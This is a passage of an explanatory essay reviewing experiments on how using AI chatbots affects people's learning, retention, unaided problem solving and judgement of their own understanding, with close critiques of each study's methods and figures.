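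Suppose, using invented numbers, that offloading gains 20 points now, the person will need the knowledge ten times, and L − U is 10 points. If the tool is available 90% of the time, the expected loss is 10 × 0.1 × 10 = 10 points, so offloading is worthwhile. If the tool is available only 70% of the time, the expected loss is 10 × 0.3 × 10 = 30 points, so it isn't. The break-even point is 80%. In Kelly and Risko's first experiment, L − U was 47 − 24 = 23 points. With that value and the other numbers unchanged, the tool would have to be available more than 91% of the time for offloading to be worthwhile.

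The manager can't easily consult a model while a colleague waits for an answer, so p is close to zero in the meeting. With the invented numbers, offloading would still be worthwhile for one meeting, because the loss would be about 10 points. It would no longer be worthwhile by the third meeting with similar questions.

The rule omits several things that matter:

- **Errors.** It assumes that offloading costs nothing while the tool is available. If the tool is wrong, a person who never learned the work may not notice.
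- **Stakes.** It counts every use equally, although being unable to answer the board is worse than having to reread a memo at one's desk.
- **Other learning.** It leaves out anything else the person learns with the time and attention saved, unless that is part of the gain.
- **Misjudgement.** People have to guess L. Those who underrate their own abilities will guess too low, and offloading will look cheaper than it is.
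- **Change over time.** It treats L and U as fixed. A person may relearn the work the first time the tool fails, or get steadily worse at it through years of disuse.

### Skills and basic abilities

The effects of years of offloading would depend on which mental skills or abilities a person stops using. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, distinguish learned skills, such as doing arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic cognitive abilities, such as selective attention and working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it). Skills depend on knowledge and practice, while basic abilities support many different skills.

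Handing a whole task to AI is likely to weaken people's skills, because people need practice both to acquire a skill and to keep it. High-school students who could have AI solve their practice problems later did worse without it than students who had never had it. Endoscopists' detection rates fell in cases where their AI aid was unavailable. Knowledge is also at risk, since people who used AI to read up on a topic learned less than those who used web search.

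Basic abilities may be more resilient, but the argument is indirect. People who train on tests of memory or attention mostly get better at those particular tests, which suggests that the underlying abilities are hard to change. If practice barely improves them, a lack of it may do little harm. But an ability that training can't raise could still decline through disuse. Cash and colleagues also note that schooling is associated with modest changes in basic abilities, and that nobody yet knows the effect of offloading for decades or from early childhood.

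Turning a hunch into an argument is a learned skill, so on this account a manager who has a model finish every hunch should expect to get worse at it. The manager should still be about as able to concentrate or keep several points in mind. The effect depends heavily on what the manager hands over. Cash and colleagues give the example of a student with a maths problem, who could have AI submit the answer, read through its solution, ask it to explain the solution, or ask only for a suggestion about how to start. Asking only how to start leaves the student to do most of the reasoning, and the same would be true of a manager who asked only where to look for causes.

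## How much people retain of work made with AI

Most experiments on offloading used word lists or pictures, which are very different from the manager's memo. Three research projects from 2025 used more similar tasks. People wrote essays, researched a topic or prepared a presentation with a chatbot, and the researchers then tested what they had retained. The researchers set the topics, so none of the participants started with a half-formed idea of their own. The experiments were therefore closer to delegating a task to AI than to having it finish an idea, though many participants did part of the work themselves.

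### Quoting your own essay

Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine and the third with neither, and each group used the same method in all three sessions. The researchers asked participants to quote from their essays and to say how much of the work was their own.

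The ChatGPT users were significantly worse at quoting than either of the other groups. They also reported the least ownership, and the people who wrote without tools reported the most.

The search group quoted about as well as the group with no tools. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on*, a critique of the study, that this result is hard to reconcile with the study's broader claim that people build up more "cognitive debt" the more work they hand to a tool. Cognitive debt is Kosmyna and colleagues' name for the reduced mental engagement they report. A simpler explanation is that people who searched the web still had to write their own sentences, while ChatGPT users could take theirs from the model. That would be the generation effect in a real piece of writing.

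Quoting is weak evidence of understanding, though, since a person can forget every sentence of an essay and still defend its argument. Stanković and colleagues add that a model's sentences may be more complex, and so harder to repeat. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments, which would have been a better test, but didn't report the answers.

The low ownership ratings may simply be accurate. If ChatGPT wrote most of a person's essay, that person is right to claim little ownership of it.

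### Brain recordings and the fourth session

The participants also wore scalp electrodes that recorded their brains' electrical activity while they wrote, a technique called electroencephalography (EEG). Kosmyna and colleagues used the recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how closely the signals at different electrodes were linked. They report the strongest and most widespread connectivity in people writing without tools, less in the search group and the least in the ChatGPT group.

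Stanković and colleagues question whether the analysis supports this ranking. The study counts "significant connections", meaning connections that are stronger in one group than in another, so a group with few of them may still have plenty of brain activity. The ranking also changes with the signal's frequency. In the beta band, one of the standard frequency ranges, the ChatGPT group has more significant connections than the people without tools.

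Another problem is that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests. Even if the groups did not differ, 1,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50 false positives. Kosmyna and colleagues say they corrected for multiple comparisons, but their critics couldn't tell from the paper how consistently they did so.

Even a sound measurement of brain activity would leave open the main question, whether people are worse off once the model is gone. People who have a model write for them are doing less writing, so we should expect their brains to be less busy.

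Eighteen of the participants came back for a fourth session and wrote on topics they had already covered. Those who had been using ChatGPT now wrote alone, and those who had been writing alone now used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users showed reduced brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpret as a sign of under-engagement. According to the paper's abstract, the people who had started without AI remembered more.

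But the paper contradicts itself on this last point. Stanković and colleagues found that the former ChatGPT users have the better quoting score in its results section, while the other group has it in the discussion. Until somebody resolves this, we can't tell from the fourth session which group remembered more. That session also had no group that returned to a familiar topic with the same tool as before, so we can't separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of practice.

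The study was small even before two-thirds of its participants dropped out of the comparison. Stanković and colleagues calculate that this design needs about 159 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Researchers often accept an 80% chance, which would still require about 100 people on the same assumptions. Evangelista (2026) argues in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* that the study's problems are conceptual as well as technical.

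Kosmyna has been more cautious than much of the publicity. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, Kosmyna warns against overinterpreting the results, which come from a few dozen people and can't show whether habitual chatbot use changes how people think. In the *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, the team asks journalists not to use words such as "dumb" and "brain rot", and explains that it released the paper before peer review to get feedback sooner. In these statements, the researchers concede that the study was small and short, but they don't answer the criticisms of the statistics or explain the contradictory quoting results.

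### Explaining a topic to someone else

Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, gave people a task closer to what the manager faces on Thursday. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants in all, people learned about an assigned topic either from a chatbot's summaries, which found and combined the information for them, or from ordinary web search. They then wrote advice on the topic for a friend without using either tool.

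People who had used AI spent less time learning, learned less and felt less ownership of what they knew, according to Cash and colleagues. The advice they wrote was also shorter and less distinctive. In one experiment, 1,501 people who didn't know which tool each writer had used judged the AI users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, as infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports.

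Melumad and Yun found that people who read a single chatbot summary came away with shallower knowledge than people who read web results, even when both contained the same facts. They suggest this is because web search makes people open pages, decide what matters and fit the pieces together, whereas with a summary that work is already done. This matches the relational-processing account of the generation effect, in which people remember connections better when they have to make them.

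Adding sources to the summary didn't help much. Melumad, writing in ScienceAlert, describes an experiment in which a version of GPT gave live web links with its answers. Once participants had the summary, they had little motivation to look at the sources, and they still came away with shallower knowledge than people who used standard Google. Likewise, the manager might not open any of the links if the memo came with one for each of its three causes.

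Melumad and Yun judged whether learning was "shallow" from participants' own reports, human ratings and software that extracts information from text, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. Self-reports alone would be weak evidence. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which students using ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. The ratings by outside judges are therefore more convincing than the participants' own reports.

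People who write advice have to choose what matters and explain it in their own words, so the task tests part of understanding as well as recall. But nobody asked the participants afterward what would follow if one of their facts were wrong, or how the advice would apply to a different case.

People who know a subject well can also write short, generic advice if they don't care much about the task. The AI users felt less invested in their advice, and PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. A manager about to face colleagues has more reason to try, so the difference might be smaller at work. It could also be larger, because colleagues, unlike readers of written advice, can ask follow-up questions.

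### A surprise test after 45 days

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, tested what business students at a Brazilian university still knew weeks after using AI, which neither of these projects shows. The students had two weeks to research an assigned topic in artificial intelligence and prepare a ten-minute presentation for a small group of classmates. Barcaui randomly assigned 60 of them to use ChatGPT, which could explain concepts, suggest examples, combine sources and structure the presentation. Another 60 could use course notes, textbooks, library databases and ordinary web search. Barcaui did not record how much of each presentation came from ChatGPT.

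About 45 days later, the students took a surprise test without AI. Those who had used ChatGPT got 57.5% of the questions right, compared with 68.5% for the others. The effect size was 0.68, with a margin of error from 0.24 to 1.12.

These figures cover 85 of the 120 students who started. Barcaui reports 43 ChatGPT users and 42 others. The two groups lost almost the same number of students, which is reassuring, but they may have lost different kinds of students. For example, if the less motivated ChatGPT users stayed away while the less motivated students in the other group turned up, the true gap would be larger than the reported one.

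The test comes closer to measuring understanding than asking people to quote from an essay does. Its 20 multiple-choice questions asked students to apply a concept to a new situation or choose between plausible alternatives, so a memorised definition would not have been enough. But students didn't have to produce an answer or explain their choices.

It is less clear what the students were remembering. Barcaui assigned each student one topic, but the questions covered all the topics evenly, so many may have been about material that a student had met only in classmates' presentations, if at all. If so, part of the 11-point gap comes from questions on topics the students never researched, with or without ChatGPT. However, the paper also says that everyone studied the same set of topics, which is hard to reconcile with each student being assigned only one.

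Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, but nobody tested the students just after their presentations, and the paper's forgetting curves assume that both groups started at 100%. The ChatGPT users may have forgotten more, or they may have learned less in the first place. The manager would need a different remedy in each case, since rereading the memo before the meeting helps with a forgotten argument but helps less with one the manager never followed.

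### How much of the loss is lost study time

Barcaui's ChatGPT users said they spent an average of 3.2 hours on the task, compared with 5.8 hours for the other group. Since they spent little more than half as long, they probably learned less.

Barcaui tried to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of study time by estimating how the groups would have scored with equal study time. The gap shrank from 1.1 points to 0.65 on a ten-point scale, so study time did not explain about 60% of it. Barcaui takes this as evidence that using ChatGPT was harmful in itself. But the students estimated their own study times, and the two groups' times barely overlapped. The averages were 2.6 hours apart, while individual times typically varied by only about an hour around each average. The adjustment therefore depends heavily on extrapolation.

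One of the published figures must also be wrong. The averages and standard deviations for study time imply a test statistic (t) of about 10.9, but the paper reports 4.92. The error doesn't affect the comparison of test scores, whose figures are consistent with each other, but it is another reason not to rely on the adjustment for study time.

Contractor and Reyes avoided the problem by running their experiment in supervised sessions, where students had little chance to use AI to finish early and do something else. Students without AI spent an average of 32.6 of the available 35 minutes on the task, and students with AI spent almost exactly as long. Those with AI spent about five percentage points less of their time writing and about four points more reading and searching.

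| | Study time of AI users | AI users' results without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Melumad and Yun | Shorter than with web search | Shorter, less helpful advice |
| Barcaui | 3.2 hours, against 5.8 | 11 points lower after 45 days |
| Contractor and Reyes | About equal | 5.1 points higher after a week |

The pattern suggests that AI harms learning most when people use it to finish sooner. Contractor and Reyes similarly say that their result measures learning per unit of time, while many students outside the laboratory use AI to save time.

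Field evidence fits this explanation. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's own AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an online tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised retention questions. Nobody assigned those students to use AI, so other changes over the decade may have contributed.

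Time is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the table's three studies differ in other ways. Contractor and Reyes tested students at a selective American college after one week, while Barcaui tested students after more than six weeks. The American students' early advantage may also be slightly inflated, because those with AI access were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the immediate test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for about 2.2 points of their 6.7-point lead. How people use the time also matters. Students who used AI mainly for explanations were still 0.29 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group a week later, while those who had it do the work were 0.19 ahead, a difference small enough to be chance.

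The manager used a model to save an evening, and so resembles Barcaui's students more than those in the supervised sessions. A manager who spent that evening questioning the model about its three causes might learn more that way than by searching the web.

### Why the averages look better

Pooled results are more favourable to AI than Barcaui's experiment. *The calculator analogy* reports that four large meta-analyses from 2025 all associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement. Contractor and Reyes find a smaller average gain of 0.18 standard deviations across 13 randomised experiments.

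Part of the difference arises because some studies measure achievement by scoring work that students did with AI. Contractor and Reyes cite research by Strömberg and colleagues in which AI raised students' homework scores and lowered their exam scores. A meta-analysis would show a gain for these students if it used their homework scores and a loss if it used their exam scores.

The distortion can be large. In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, students who had AI do the work had an essay advantage of 0.54 standard deviations, and that advantage was gone a week later.

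A test can also favour AI users when they take it without AI. If they practised with a chatbot that asked exam-style questions, that practice will help them on an exam with the same kind of question, whether or not the chatbot was any better than a workbook.

Access to ChatGPT during the final test doesn't explain every positive average. Lawson and colleagues found that students had this access in seven of the 63 comparisons behind the 0.70 average they re-examined. If all 63 had counted equally and the other 56 had averaged zero, those seven would have needed an average effect of 6.3 standard deviations, which is implausibly large. Most of the 0.70 must have another source, such as extra teaching, practice or time for the ChatGPT group, or a real benefit from using ChatGPT.

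An average can also hide results that point in opposite directions. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, pooled 12 studies of language models as personalised learning aids, with 955 participants. The average gain in theoretical knowledge was 0.53, and the margin of error for that average ran from 0.13 to 0.94. The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −0.81 to 1.88, so using a language model in a similar course could seriously harm learning or greatly improve it. The researchers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low.

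Delayed tests are especially scarce. Contractor and Reyes count two other experiments that measured retention, one of cover-letter writing after 24 hours and one of modifying computer code after a week. Both found an advantage of 0.41 for people who had used AI. Barcaui's experiment, which they do not count, found a larger disadvantage. The results may differ partly because the AI helped in different ways. Cash and colleagues cite the cover-letter experiment as a case of people learning by imitating AI's writing, whereas Barcaui's students could let ChatGPT do much of the work of preparing the presentation.

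## How people solve problems once the AI is taken away

Without AI, the manager has to answer the colleague's question about charging for returns. The answer isn't in the memo, so working it out is a better sign of understanding than recalling what the memo said.

How well people solve problems without the AI is still an imperfect sign of how well they understand the material. Plenty of people can divide 3/4 by 1/2 by flipping the second fraction and multiplying, but couldn't say why that works. When a test problem closely resembles a practice problem, people may solve it just by repeating the steps. People who do understand the material can also fail because they are tired or don't care. If they skip questions and the test counts those as wrong, their scores look the same as those of people who are stuck.

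Researchers have tested how well people solve problems without AI after using it, in studies covering fractions, reading questions, school mathematics and computer programming. In every study, the researchers set the problems and the AI could solve them completely. The studies therefore mostly test delegation, though many participants used AI for only part of the work.

### Fractions and reading questions

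Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with a total of 1,222 participants. In Experiment 1, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5. A randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so participants could get the right answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The control group did all 15 problems alone.

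People who had lost access to AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the control group. They also skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11% for the control group. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

The true gap is probably smaller than 17 points. The researchers wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with AI could pass that check using its answers. This check and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group probably lost more of its weakest members, which would make the AI group look worse.

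Experiment 2 fixed this with 667 new people. Everyone first tried three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded those who solved none, which removed similar shares of the two groups (about 12% and 13%). They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when they removed the AI. The gap shrank to six points. The fairer exclusion rule probably explains part of the change, but seeing the solutions to the early problems may also have served as a refresher for people who then relied on AI.

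| | Solved after AI | Solved, control | Skipped after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The difference in skipping in Experiment 2 could easily be chance. The other differences in the table are statistically significant.

Experiment 3 is closer to the manager's situation. The 201 participants read pairs of short texts that disagreed, for instance about whether esports are sports, and chose how one writer would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without AI, then three more without it. The last three covered new subjects, including bus lanes and library fines, so nobody could answer from memory. The effect size was 0.42, about twice the 0.20 in Experiment 2. However, participants chose a response from four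 options, whereas the manager has to come up with one. The practice questions also had the same format as the test, so part of the control group's gain may have been skill at that format.

One of the three final fraction problems was an exact copy of a practice problem. People who had worked it out themselves might have remembered the answer, so the fraction scores may partly measure memory.

### People who asked for answers

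At the end of Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had mainly used it.

| Use of AI during practice | People | Solved without AI | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no access | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have already been better at fractions or more willing to keep trying. The 11-point difference therefore doesn't show that the people who took answers would have done that much better if they had asked for hints.

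The 37 people who ignored the AI practised alone, like the control group, but scored 12 points higher. Since neither group had help, the 37 were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. If so, the rest of the AI group started out slightly weaker than the control group.

People were assigned to the groups at random, so without AI the whole AI group should have averaged about 77%. If the 37 would have scored 89% anyway, the other 271 would have averaged about 75%. They actually averaged 68%, so we estimate that using AI lowered their average by about seven points. We can't tell from the experiment how much of that loss came from people who took answers and how much from people who asked for hints.

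Liu and colleagues point out that the groups scored similarly on the three easy problems at the start. But those problems took only one step each, so the scores are weak evidence of who will persevere with a three-step problem. People who took answers from the AI later scored 11 points below their early scores, while people who ignored it scored 11 points above theirs. Ignoring the AI can't explain that rise.

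Other studies have the same difficulty. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, studied groups of 139 and 111 people solving problems in games. Those who explained their own thinking to the AI tended to do better later without it, and those who asked for solutions tended to do worse. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. Participants chose whether to ask, but the experiment also varied the cost of asking, which they did not choose. Comparing people who faced high and low costs would therefore be fairer than comparing askers with non-askers.

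Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes the kind of help a system offers from how much of the thinking a person does. Researchers have randomly assigned the kind of help, but in the studies Fan reviews they have only observed how much of the thinking people do.

### A chatbot that gives answers and a tutor that withholds them

In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues assigned different kinds of help in a study of nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without notes or AI. Each exam problem was similar to a practice problem.

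The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some had GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on GPT-4. Others had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was told to give hints and withhold the full solution. The control classes had only their notes and textbook.

| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
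| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The scores for the two AI conditions are estimates that adjust for differences such as students' earlier grades. Students with GPT Base scored about 50% higher than the control group in practice, but lower than the control group in the exam. The exam difference was 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.2 standard deviations, much the same as in Liu and colleagues' Experiment 2. It is often quoted as 17% because the average score was low.

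GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but neither raised nor lowered exam scores, so students who looked far ahead in practice had learned about as much as those with a textbook. Classes were randomly assigned to the chatbots, which makes this much stronger evidence than the comparison between people who chose answers and people who chose hints.

We still can't be sure that withholding answers made the difference. GPT Tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had neither, and it gave the right answer only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it. Students who used GPT Base might have done worse in the exam because they learned wrong methods from it.

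Bastani and colleagues checked whether students did especially badly on exam problems when GPT Base had often used faulty reasoning on the matching practice problem. The faulty reasoning clearly lowered practice scores, but the researchers found no clear effect on the exam. They conclude that students were copying answers without taking in the method, and the message logs support this, since students most often just asked GPT Base for the answer. The test is not decisive, though, because the estimated exam loss on problems where GPT Base made no errors, 3.5 points, is too imprecise to rule out zero.

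In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the AI had the correct solution to every fraction problem, but people still did worse on their own afterwards. A chatbot can therefore weaken unaided performance without misleading anyone.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Everyone could read instructions and search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

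The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs Tamkin. This 17-point gap is an absolute difference, unlike the 17% from the Turkish school, and the effect size is much larger, at 0.74. Shen and Tamkin also describe the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

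Among the quiz's three kinds of question, the gap was largest for debugging (finding and diagnosing errors in code), smaller for Trio's concepts, and smallest for reading code and saying what it does. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so the result is tentative and worth following up. It matters for people who review AI-written code, because they need to debug the code to find out why it fails.

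People who used the AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. All of them completed both tasks, while four people in the control group didn't. Some AI users spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and grouped 24 of the AI users by six patterns of use.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
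|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 86% score comes from two people. The other two high-scoring patterns only matched the control group, so programmers who used them seem to have avoided a loss rather than gained from the AI. The programmers also chose their own approach, so better programmers may simply have asked better questions.

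The people who had the AI fix or check their code took the longest and scored the lowest, so lost study time can't explain their result. Their use of AI may also be the closest to having it finish a half-formed idea, because they brought it work in progress instead of asking for the whole thing. But there were only four of them, and people who are struggling are more likely to need their code fixed.

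AI users who typed out the AI's code scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it. Typing out ChatGPT's mnemonics also didn't make up for not inventing them.

### Lost practice, lower persistence or too few errors

The simplest explanation for these losses is that people practiced less, which is how Cash and colleagues explain the Turkish result. If they are right, people should lose only the skill they left to the AI.

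Results from the online mathematics tutor discussed earlier fit this explanation. Study time and supervised scores fell after ChatGPT's release. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Fan also reports that scores on unsupervised work rose, as we would expect if students were having AI do their practice.

Differences in practice might also explain why Contractor and Reyes found a benefit from AI. The AI did some of their students' writing, which the knowledge tests didn't measure, and left them more time for reading. But a week later these students also wrote unaided essays with better style and closer attention to the question, despite having practised writing less. They may have learned from the AI's explanations or example, in which case practising less doesn't always leave people less skilled.

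Liu and colleagues put more weight on persistence and suggest two ways AI might reduce it. People who get answers in seconds may come to feel that ordinary work is slow and tiring. They may also miss the chance to find out what they can do alone, and so give up on problems they could have solved. The researchers didn't measure either effect. People may also have given up because they were annoyed at suddenly losing a useful tool. The control group in Experiment 2 lost a sidebar too, but theirs held only examples they had already seen.

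Skipping explains at most about half of the gap. In Experiment 1, the AI group's skip rate was nine percentage points higher and its solve rate was 17 points lower. Even if the group had solved every extra problem it skipped, it would still have been eight points behind. The proportions are similar in the other two experiments. People can also give up by guessing, so reduced effort may explain more of the gap than skipping alone does. But the Turkish students had good reason to try, because their exam counted towards their grades, and they still did worse.

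Shen and Tamkin think the AI users learned less because they ran into fewer errors. The typical programmer in the control group ran into three errors, and the typical AI user only one. Many of the control group's errors came from misusing Trio, so fixing them meant learning how it works. This would explain why the gap between the two groups' scores was largest in debugging. It also fits the results of the AI users who asked the AI only about concepts. They ran into many errors, fixed them on their own and scored well.

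Fixing errors is a kind of practice, so this explanation overlaps with lost practice, but it puts more weight on the errors themselves. If it is right, a programmer could let AI write most of the code and lose little, as long as the programmer fixed the errors. The manager could similarly look for orders that don't fit the memo's three causes, such as those that customers abandoned before seeing the fee.

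New experiments could separate the explanations, because they predict different results.

| Change to the experiment | Lost practice | Lower persistence | Too few errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a skill that AI didn't help with | No loss | Some loss | No loss |
| Pay for correct answers in the final test | Loss remains | Loss shrinks | Loss remains |
| Plant errors in the AI's work for people to fix | Loss shrinks a little | Unclear | Loss mostly disappears |
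| Test people the next day | Loss remains | Loss may fade | Loss remains |

Liu and colleagues, Bastani and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin all tested people in the same session in which they had used AI, so a brief loss of patience and a lasting gap in skill would look the same in the results.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants practised fractions with or without AI. Those with AI knew from the start that they would take the test alone, so if they still do worse than the control group, surprise at losing the AI can't be the reason. The researchers also asked participants to rate their mental effort and to predict how many of the six test problems they would solve. Those answers could show whether AI users find unaided work harder, as Liu and colleagues suggest, and whether they misjudge what they can do alone.

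## Whether people notice what they have not understood

The Turkish students who practised with the plain chatbot did worse in the exam, but according to *Designing Against Deskilling* they did not realise it. People can only fix the gaps in their understanding that they notice. A manager can question the model about a confusing part of the memo or cut it, but if they wrongly think the whole memo makes sense, they may not find out until a colleague asks about it on Thursday.

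### How people judge their own understanding

People have no direct way to measure how well they understand something, so they rely on cues such as fluency, which is how easily a text reads or an answer comes to mind. Fluency is a useful cue when people do their own writing, because they tend to get stuck where their reasoning has a gap, as Requarth's scientist did. The finished text is normally a good cue too. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a beginner's essay usually reads like one, but that a beginner using AI can produce an essay that reads like an expert's.

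The manager's memo reads smoothly, but the manager never had to get from the fee to its three causes, so they had no chance to get stuck. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes this as a recurring pattern, especially among novices. Instant, fluent answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally prompts people to check. A completion could be more misleading than a delegated memo because it builds on the manager's own hunch, which makes it feel familiar. This is a guess, since the AI experiments on this question tested delegation rather than completion.

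Explanations can make people feel that they understand more than they do. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), people looked at charts showing how an AI system had reached its result. Adding an AI-written explanation raised their ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and their trust also rose. The higher ratings may have been justified. But *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt that they understood an AI system after reading explanations of its behaviour, then did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

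The feeling still has some value, though. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who found a model's reasoning helpful tended to conclude that its answer was correct. When they found the reasoning unhelpful, they trusted the answer less, and most of those answers were wrong. So a confusing explanation is a good reason to doubt an answer, but answers with clear explanations still need checking.

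### Explaining how a zip works

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) showed that people can discover gaps in their understanding by trying to explain something. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants learned to use a seven-point scale from shallow to deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how each of four items works. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

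Participants rated their understanding of items lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't explain all of it. Later researchers found the illusion in children and in adult experts as well as novices.

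One likely reason is that people confuse different levels of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how a device works may answer an easier question, such as what it does or how to use it. The manager can easily say that the delivery fee drives customers away, and may mistake this for knowing how it does so.

### Searching the internet

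Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015), in *Searching for Explanations*, found that people mistake access to information for their own understanding. Some participants searched the internet for explanations, and then everyone rated how well they could answer unrelated questions. Those who had searched rated themselves higher. The effect remained when both groups had spent the same time on the same content, and also when the searches had turned up nothing useful.

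Participants might have thought they were rating what they could explain with the internet's help. To avoid this, the researchers asked them in one experiment how active their brains would be while they answered, with more activity standing for better explanations. Those who had searched the internet expected more activity. Other experiments ruled out general overconfidence as the cause. *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) replicated the main result in four experiments. People who had searched for explanations rated their ability to explain more highly than people who had only read the same explanations.

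Typing a question to a chatbot is much like searching, so it may have the same effect. However, Melumad and Yun based their conclusion that chatbot users learned less partly on the users' own reports of their learning, which suggests that some users noticed. They were compared with people who had searched the web, so they may still overrate their understanding, but less than web searchers do.

### Adopting wrong answers

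Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people adopt an AI's answers to puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

In Study 1, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, while 238 others could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to about half the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short rationale. This was delegation, since the researchers supplied the puzzles and ChatGPT gave complete answers. The study measured people's accuracy while they had access to ChatGPT and didn't test what they had understood.

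People consulted ChatGPT on about half the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. The table gives the share of puzzles that people solved in Studies 1 and 3. In Study 3, some people received payment and feedback. The AI columns include puzzles on which people chose not to consult ChatGPT.

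| | No AI available | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure overstates how gullible people were, because the wrong answers were ones people tend to think of themselves, and some participants would have given them anyway. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the AI misled people. But some participants may have read the rationale carefully and found it convincing, rather than accepting the answer without thinking.

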